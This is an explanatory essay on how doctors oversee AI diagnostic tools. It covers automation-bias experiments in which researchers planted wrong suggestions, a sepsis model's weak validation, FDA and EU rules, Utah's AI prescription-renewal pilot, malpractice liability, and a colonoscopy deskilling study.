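If a drug database prints a dose ten times too high, a doctor can check the dose against a second database, and so can a pharmacist who has never met the patient. No database can confirm that a particular man has gastroenteritis. To check that diagnosis, the doctor has to ask him whether the vomiting came before the pain, press on his abdomen and decide how much each finding counts, which means making most of the diagnosis herself.

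Sánchez suggests that accurate LLMs have added so little to doctors' performance because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits what researchers have observed elsewhere. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A doctor who uses an LLM to save time loses much of that time if she checks the answer properly.

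Marks on images are easier to check, but they don't help a doctor find what the software missed. If colonoscopy software draws no box around a polyp, the doctor will find it only if she searches the screen as carefully as she would without the software.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Supervisors need the skill that the machine replaced, but they now practice it less. (Whether doctors lose skill this way over time is a separate question.) Bainbridge added that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the people monitoring it have "an impossible task", because they can't tell which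 decisions to accept.

A doctor who is less accurate than a system overall can still catch some of its errors if she has evidence it lacked, such as the scar from an earlier appendectomy, so "impossible" is too strong for medicine. But Bainbridge's argument applies when the doctor and the system have the same evidence and the system is better at weighing it. She may then notice that they disagree but be unable to tell which is wrong.

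### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers have tested how well doctors catch wrong verdicts by planting some. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides the patient's further care. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

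| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped, but these radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labeled wrongly. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could mean further tests for a healthy woman.

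The experiment shows that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. Thirty percent of the suggestions in the second set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. The table compares readings made with good and bad advice, but it has no baseline because the radiologists never read the mammograms unaided.

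Following a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily irrational, since a doctor who sensibly defers to a more accurate system will also adopt its errors. Calling this a bias requires showing that she scrutinized the output too little or trusted it more than its record justified. Some trust was reasonable after ten correct suggestions in a row. Human advice can mislead doctors too. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

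In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan to test whether AI errors mislead doctors even after training (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

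Graders scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, evidence and next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

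These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, only that 20 hours of training left a large effect in place. (A later trial, which Sheikh and Alizai co-wrote, tests whether warning cues help.)

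Errors of omission are harder to study because the doctor isn't responding to anything visible. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 examinations unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. Their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the tool missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports.

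The readers' eyes moved almost as they had before. On the missed cancers, they fixated 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These are averages over whole images, so they could hide a larger change around the tumor. But it seems unlikely that the readers stopped looking. They may have looked at a faint shadow and then dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

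False alarms, by contrast, did no harm in this study. When the tool marked something in a healthy breast, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% unaided. This may be partly because each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score could reassure a reader already worried about the same spot.

A study with ten readers and a test set made up mostly of cancers can't show how many cancers screening programs miss in this way. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, is better evidence. It found no increase in interval cancers with AI support, so any cancers that radiologists overlooked because of the software did not outnumber the additional ones it helped them find. Some women could still be harmed because a radiologist missed a cancer they would have seen without the software.

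### Whether explanations help

Thomas Dratsch, the radiologist who led the experiment with false suggestions, proposed teaching users how a system reasons. Developers often go further and attach an explanation to each output. A doctor who could see that a verdict rested on something irrelevant could reject it without redoing the whole diagnosis.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked on two cases unaided, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw a heat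 map with each prediction.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which can indicate a patient's age but not an infection. A clinician who understood the maps should have ignored the prediction.

| Model's predictions | Change from unaided accuracy, no heat map | Change with heat map |
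|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The participants were right 73.0% of the time unaided. The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy lost to biased predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. On these estimates, the predictions without heat maps would do more good than harm if fewer than about one in five were biased. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three.

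In a newer and more encouraging experiment, radiologists followed deliberately altered AI advice about half as often when it came with heat maps. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

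Heat maps may work better here than in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment because breast radiologists are used to judging whether a particular spot deserves attention. But the heat maps always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms a third time. They had at least a month between sessions to forget the images, but practice could still explain part of the improvement. The study also had only six readers, so its result is worth testing in a larger study with the conditions in random order.

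An LLM can explain its answers in sentences, which doctors find easier to follow than colored patches. In the radiology trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, GPT-4's standard answers and lists of diagnoses brought no clear benefit, but radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM. The researchers conclude that such explanations help physicians find and correct the LLM's errors.

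The study's own figures on wrong diagnoses give this conclusion little support. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted the LLM's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. For those who saw the standard answer, the rate was 25.0 or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation with it was correct. The reasoning improved overall accuracy without making radiologists visibly better at rejecting errors, so most of the gain probably came from cases where the LLM was right. Radiologists did worst with a list of five possible diagnoses, which ought to encourage doubt. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, they still chose it in 63.3 to 80.0% of cases.

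Explanations can therefore make a good system more useful, but they may not stop doctors from accepting a bad system's mistakes. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The doctor also has to recognize from the explanation that something is wrong, which takes some of the knowledge the verdict was supposed to supply.

### A failure that single cases did not reveal

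Even a doctor who checks every output carefully may not discover that a system is poor. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the records software that many US hospitals use, estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, hundreds of hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

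Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 83% of those without it (its specificity).

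Out of 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would raise an alert for 23 of these and for 158 of the 930 stays without sepsis, so a doctor would find sepsis in about one alert in eight. Even a good model raises many false alarms when a disease is uncommon. A model that caught 80% of sepsis cases with the same specificity would be right in about one alert in four. A doctor who sees a few alerts on a shift can't tell these two rates apart.

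She would also get no alert for the 47 patients with sepsis whom the model missed. If she recognized the sepsis herself, she might not think about the model. To count the misses, Wong and colleagues had to find out who had developed sepsis across tens of thousands of hospital stays, including those without an alert.

Part of the gap between their result and Epic's comes from different definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients (IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so the model was useful at some hospitals but did worse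 than chance in at least one.

Epic has since replaced the first version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version in four health systems, though most alerts were still false and results again varied between institutions. The old figure of 0.63 doesn't apply to the new model, but a hospital still has to measure how well either version works on its own patients.

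Bias can stay hidden in the same way. Sánchez describes an algorithm that selected patients for additional care by using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system had spent less on equally ill Black patients, the algorithm missed many of them. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have seen a plausible number and no sign of the bias. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness instead raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

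### When checking adds errors

A doctor who checks an AI system's verdicts can introduce more errors than she corrects, even if she catches many. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a patient has appendicitis, and is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. A doctor reviews them all and catches 40% of the errors, but she also overturns 3% of the correct verdicts. She corrects 200 errors and introduces 285, so the total rises from 500 to 585.

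errors she leaves = 500 × 60% = 300

errors she adds = 9,500 × 3% = 285

The total is 585, so patients would have received more correct diagnoses if nobody had checked. She corrects 200 errors, which means she reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than 200 of the 9,500 correct verdicts, or about 2.1%. In general, she helps if

share of correct verdicts she overturns < share of errors she catches × odds that a verdict is wrong

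The more accurate the system, the harder this condition is to meet. For a doctor who catches 40% of errors, the limits are:

| System's error rate | Share of correct verdicts she can overturn before she does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

The doctor's objection works like a diagnostic test for errors by the system. She objects to 40% of wrong verdicts and 3% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 13.3, which is higher than for most findings in medicine. But only one verdict in 20 is wrong, so most of her objections are mistaken. When she objects, the probability that the system is wrong is 41%. She would do better to order a scan when she objects than to reverse the diagnosis.

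An error count also gives every error equal weight. If the 200 errors she corrects are missed cases of sepsis and the 285 she adds are unnecessary courses of antibiotics, her patients are probably better off. And if she has to choose among ten diseases rather than between yes and no, she may catch a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

Dratsch and colleagues' results show that the condition is hard to meet in practice. In their second set of 40 mammograms, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so a reader who copied every suggestion would have been right about 28 of them. If the percentages in the table above apply to that set, the very experienced radiologists were right about 28.5 on average, the moderately experienced about 25.7 and the inexperienced about 24.7. The two less experienced groups would therefore have scored higher by copying. They missed most of the errors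 and also rejected or altered roughly a fifth of the correct suggestions. Some of those changes may reflect ordinary disagreement about neighboring BI-RADS categories, which would matter less to patients than a missed cancer.

### Second opinions that share their errors

A second doctor may not catch the AI errors that the first one misses if both rely on the same system. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of cancers, or 10 in every 1,000, will get past both. But if both follow the same AI system, and it misses 10%, they can both miss the same 100 in every 1,000, in which case the second reader adds no protection.

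Most pairs of readers fall somewhere between these extremes:

share both miss = share the first misses × probability that the second misses a cancer the first has missed

If one radiologist misses 10% of cancers and a second misses half of those, both miss 5%. The eye-tracking study suggests how an AI system could raise this figure. Readers found 71% of the cancers the tool had missed when they worked unaided, but 39% with the tool switched on. At those rates, two independent readers working unaided would both miss about 8% of these cancers. With the tool on, they would both miss about 37%, even if they had nothing else in common.

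Even without AI, radiologists miss some of the same cancers, because some are hard for everyone to see. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* shows a small, irregular mass that an AI system found and all six radiologists in a test missed, and a dense mass that all six found and the system missed. An AI system can therefore be a better second reader than another radiologist, as long as the radiologist and the system read separately. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated this with past mammograms from Victoria, Australia. Using the system as a second reader, or to settle the cases it classified with high confidence, raised sensitivity by 1.9 to 2.5% over existing practice. The researchers also modeled automation bias, because a radiologist who sees the system's answer first may no longer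 read independently.

Doctors can easily overlook that two opinions rely on the same LLM. A doctor might ask OpenEvidence about the young man and then ask a colleague for a second opinion, without knowing that the colleague will also enter the findings into OpenEvidence. If the two doctors agree, they may have learned little more than that the LLM gives similar answers to similar questions.

Getting a second opinion from a different LLM helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and in screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same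 company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not give more independent second opinions.

The 60% comes from test questions and may not carry over to diagnosis, but a rough calculation shows why it would matter if it did. If two LLMs each give the wrong diagnosis in 100 of 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both are right in 810 cases and both are wrong in 10. If they choose at random among three wrong diagnoses, they agree in about three of those 10, so when they agree, they are wrong 0.4% of the time. If instead both are wrong in 60 cases and give the same wrong diagnosis in 60% of them, they agree on a wrong diagnosis in 36 cases and are both right in 860. Their agreement is then wrong 4% of the time, about ten times as often. A doctor who assumed their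 errors were independent and stopped investigating whenever they agreed would accept far more wrong diagnoses than she expected.

Even if two LLMs had nothing else in common, both would depend on what the first doctor typed in. If she did not record that the young man vomited before the pain began, neither LLM can take it into account.

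## Who must be able to explain and answer for the diagnosis

Suppose the LLM diagnosed the young man with gastroenteritis, the doctor accepted the diagnosis and sent him home, and his appendix burst that night. He may ask her why she thought it was safe for him to leave, and he may sue. Although the LLM did most of the weighing of the evidence, it can't lose a license or pay damages. A person or a company has to answer for the mistake, and the law still mostly assumes that this will be the doctor.

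### When decision support escapes device regulation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose patients. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A program is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

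1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from an instrument such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or in general, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
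4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a particular patient.

The last criterion, review, is close to the distinction between consulting a reference and delegating judgment. The software may be exempt if the doctor can follow its reasoning and decide for herself. If she has to accept its output on trust, it is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

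The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, gives dozens of examples.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs using a database of studies, supplies the full reports and identifies those closest to the patient | Exempt | The doctor can review the basis |
| Ranks depression treatments in a similar way, without the full reports or the closest studies | Device | She can't review the basis |
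| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from a few standard measurements | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | One output, but she has time to review it |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | It gives a specific, urgent output |
| Marks abnormalities on a scan | Device | It analyzes an image |

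Mammography and colonoscopy software is therefore a medical device even if it explains its output well. For other software, the FDA recommends that makers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and give enough detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the patients in it resemble her own. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected information about the patient being diagnosed.

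A large training set does not make up for leaving out this information. In another of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics reads a patient's record, including the written mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. The program is a device because the doctor can't tell which inputs it used, whether its makers tested it on separate cases, or which variables most affected its recommendations.

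### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The main change concerns software that gives only one answer. According to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the FDA still interprets "recommendations" in the statute as requiring a list of options, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One new example in the guidance is a program that offers a single diagnosis because the alternatives are "highly improbable."

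However, a large part of the doctor's job is to judge whether the alternatives are improbable. A program that ignored the overlap between the young man's guarding and rebound tenderness, or assumed too high a base rate for appendicitis, would be more likely to present it as the only reasonable diagnosis. The exception works as intended only if the program's maker has already got the probabilities right.

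Covington points out that the FDA defines neither "clinically appropriate" nor "time-critical", so it is unclear whether a program for suspected appendicitis would count as time-critical. The guidance lists AI techniques among the methods a maker might describe, so the firm slightly overstates its case when it says the guidance does not address AI. But the guidance does not explain how a medical chatbot could meet the review criterion.

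On August 18, the FDA announced a discussion paper on such systems (FDA, 2026). The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed "competency assessment" modeled loosely on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. Scrutiny would increase with the system's autonomy and the clinical importance of its task. The discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. Patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments on it, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

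### Being able to review and actually reviewing

The review criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so a program can satisfy it even if no doctor ever opens the studies it links to. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to consider anything besides the software's output. But time pressure is not the only cause of this bias, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had about 12 minutes for each case.

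Suppose an exempt program gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A doctor reviews the basis of one recommendation in five, chosen at random, and catches 40% of the errors in those she reviews. She will catch four of the 50. The FDA did not examine the program before its release because it assumed doctors would judge each recommendation themselves, so neither the agency nor the doctor catches the other 46 errors.

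There is still a good argument for the exemption, because requiring clearance for every program that matches patients to guidelines would delay useful tools or keep them from doctors altogether. And when a maker publishes its sources and test results, a hospital or researcher can examine them even if the doctor on duty doesn't. But neither the statute nor the guidance requires anyone to measure how often doctors review this information.

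The European Union makes human review a requirement for regulated systems, not a reason to exempt them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Doctors can be aware of the bias and still be subject to it, so a hospital that only warns its staff may formally comply without catching more errors.

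AI in a medical device is generally classed as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 14 was due to apply to such devices in August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed this to August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review).

### Verdicts without a doctor

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens people with diabetes for retinal damage without a doctor reviewing the result. The FDA authorized it in 2018. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

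In its trial, the system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, it will miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 people who don't have it. About 1.5% of people with a negative result will have the disease. Blaming the primary care doctor for the missed cases would make little sense, since clinics use the system because she can't read the photographs herself. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The AMA holds that developers of autonomous systems should bear this liability.

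The arrangement is workable because the task is narrow enough for the company to know roughly how many errors to expect and insure against them. The maker of a general-purpose LLM can't easily do this, because it doesn't know which patients doctors will ask about or what information they will leave out.

Utah is testing a less settled arrangement for treatment. The state can waive rules for selected AI companies, and has allowed Doctronic, a telehealth company, to use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. The system verifies the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health, then approves the renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

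In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewers agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended 720 renewals, and the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, for about 65 of them. In the second phase, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacist, and no doctor would hold back those 65 unless the pharmacist raised a concern. Many of them might be harmless, but the reviewers could also easily miss a question the system should have asked, because they relied on information it had gathered.

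On paper, a doctor still answers for each prescription renewal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, companies must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and patients keep their right to sue. The office also describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched".

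That is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a provider who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. The physician on the label could therefore face a lawsuit, but not state discipline, for allowing his name to be used on a renewal he never considered.

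This is probably fairer to the physician than punishing him for a decision he didn't make. It leaves the company as the obvious party to sue. The agreement preserves every legal remedy patients already had but doesn't settle which would succeed. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with that of other doctors, and in the second phase no doctor considers the individual request. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The company's insurance holds the system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, but an insurance policy doesn't bind a court.

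In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, warning that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state did not suspend the pilot, but it later tightened the rules so that doctors must check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, instead of 250 in total, before review can be reduced.

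ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to move to full automation soon. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA had signaled that it did not plan to intervene, although its own guidance classes software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. Doctronic regards its system as practicing medicine, which is for states to regulate. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026. Late that month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still said it would have to decide whether to extend the agreement, and it had not announced a decision. The office has approved other pilots, including one in which an AI system diagnoses and treats mild acne. In that pilot, two physicians must approve every prescription at first,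 and the company running it can ask for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement.

### Following or overriding the system in court

For most AI verdicts, a doctor still decides, and ordinary malpractice law applies. In the United States, she is liable if her care falls below the standard of a reasonable doctor in her field and this injures the patient. A reasonable mistake is not malpractice. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, work out the consequences for a doctor who receives an AI recommendation. If the patient is harmed, the likely results are:

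| AI system recommends | Doctor's response | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | No |
| Standard care | Rejects it and gives nonstandard care | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Follows it | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Rejects it and gives standard care | No |

The AI system's recommendation doesn't change whether the doctor is liable. If a reasonable doctor would have ordered a scan for a man with guarding and rebound tenderness, a doctor who didn't order one can't defend herself by citing an LLM's diagnosis of gastroenteritis. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. She would then forgo its unusual but correct suggestions, which may be the most valuable ones. This could change if the profession comes to regard consulting an AI system as part of standard care.

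Jurors may not follow this scheme closely. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favorably when he had accepted an AI recommendation for standard care than when he had rejected one. Rejecting a recommendation for nonstandard care did not similarly improve their judgment of him.

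In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge radiologists who had missed a diagnosis. When the radiologist had overlooked a brain bleed, about 56% of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI, 73% if an AI system had flagged the bleed, and 50% if the system had missed it too. In the brain-bleed scenario, telling participants how often the system raised false alarms largely removed the penalty for disagreeing with it.

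Participants in both experiments read short written cases, heard no expert witnesses, and did not deliberate, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The direction of the effect is still a concern, because courts see a biased sample of disagreements. If a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, no patient is injured and nobody sues. Jurors hear only about the times she was wrong and the system was right. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow the system even when her own judgment is better, which defeats the purpose of having her review it.

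### Reasons for the patient

The young man also asked why the doctor thought he could go home, and compensation would not answer that. Some philosophers argue that she owes him reasons she can defend, even if her verdict is correct. He is the one who will have the operation or go without it, so he is entitled to decide, and to decide well he must be able to question her reasons. Telling him that the system is usually right gives him a reason to rely on it, but nothing about his own case that he can question.

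Reasons also let patients correct mistakes. If a doctor tells a patient that she suspects gastroenteritis because he vomited before the pain began, he can reply that the pain came first. If she gave him only the diagnosis, he would not know there was a mistake to correct. Giving reasons therefore makes the diagnosis more likely to be right, which is a benefit whatever one thinks doctors owe their patients.

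One argument against requiring an explanation is that a patient may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis that nobody can fully explain. If a doctor who can give her reasons is right about 80 patients in 100, and an opaque system is right about 90, requiring reasons means ten more patients get a wrong diagnosis. Few of those ten would think the explanation worth the error. Doctors' explanations are also less informative than they seem, because an expert who recognizes a disease at a glance may work out her reasons afterward.

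This reply is convincing about the diagnosis but not about what to do next. Suppose an opaque system with a good record puts the young man's chance of appendicitis at 55%. That is enough for surgery if his threshold for operating is 50%. But if he considers an unnecessary operation one and a half times as bad as a necessary one is good, his threshold is 60% and he should wait for a scan. The doctor can explain this, and ask him how much he would mind an unnecessary operation, without knowing how the system arrived at 55%. She can also tell him which patients the system's makers tested it on and how often it was wrong.

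When a doctor types a case into a general-purpose LLM, usually nobody has measured the system's accuracy in similar patients. The patient then has no proven gain in accuracy to weigh against the missing explanation, so the doctor needs her own reasons for the diagnosis.

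## What happens to experienced doctors' unaided skill

Doctors who rely on AI systems for years may lose some of their ability to work out the reasons for a diagnosis, and without that ability they can't offer their own reasons to patients. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a professional once had. Researchers look for it by measuring unassisted performance, which is how well a professional does the task with the AI system switched off, although a doctor can perform worse without having lost any skill.

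### Three explanations for a fall in performance

Suppose a colonoscopist found adenomas in 30% of her patients before her hospital installed detection software. Six months later, she finds them in 25% of the patients she examines without it. She may have become worse at recognizing polyps. According to *Ontological deskilling*, an article on expertise in precision medicine, researchers attribute such losses of skill to lack of practice, the habit of leaving mental work to a machine, and the change from doing a task to supervising it. Alternatively, she may recognize polyps as well as ever but search less carefully because she is used to the software doing part of the search. It is also possible that she hasn't changed and fewer of her patients have adenomas.

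Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Test | If her skill has decayed | If she searches less carefully | If patients or conditions have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks for polyps in the same recorded colonoscopies before and after, knowing that it is a test | She finds fewer | Little change | No change |
| The hospital removes the software for good | She recovers slowly, with practice | She recovers quickly | No effect |
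| Researchers follow doctors who never had the software over the same months | No fall | No fall | A similar fall |
| Researchers check when the fall began | Gradually, over months or years | Within days or weeks | When the patients or conditions changed |

The hospital should know the cause before it responds. A doctor who has lost skill needs retraining, one who has become less careful may need only a reminder, and if the patients have changed, there is nothing to correct. More than one explanation can be true. Carelessness can also lead to lost skill, because a doctor who searches badly for several years sees fewer polyps and gets less practice at recognizing them.

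### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of how doctors perform without AI after they have become used to it. Four Polish endoscopy centers installed Olympus's AI detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers later used the centers' records to compare diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each center after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

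Before the software was installed, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterward, on days without the software, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, mainly for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The detection rate fell at all four centers and for most of the doctors.

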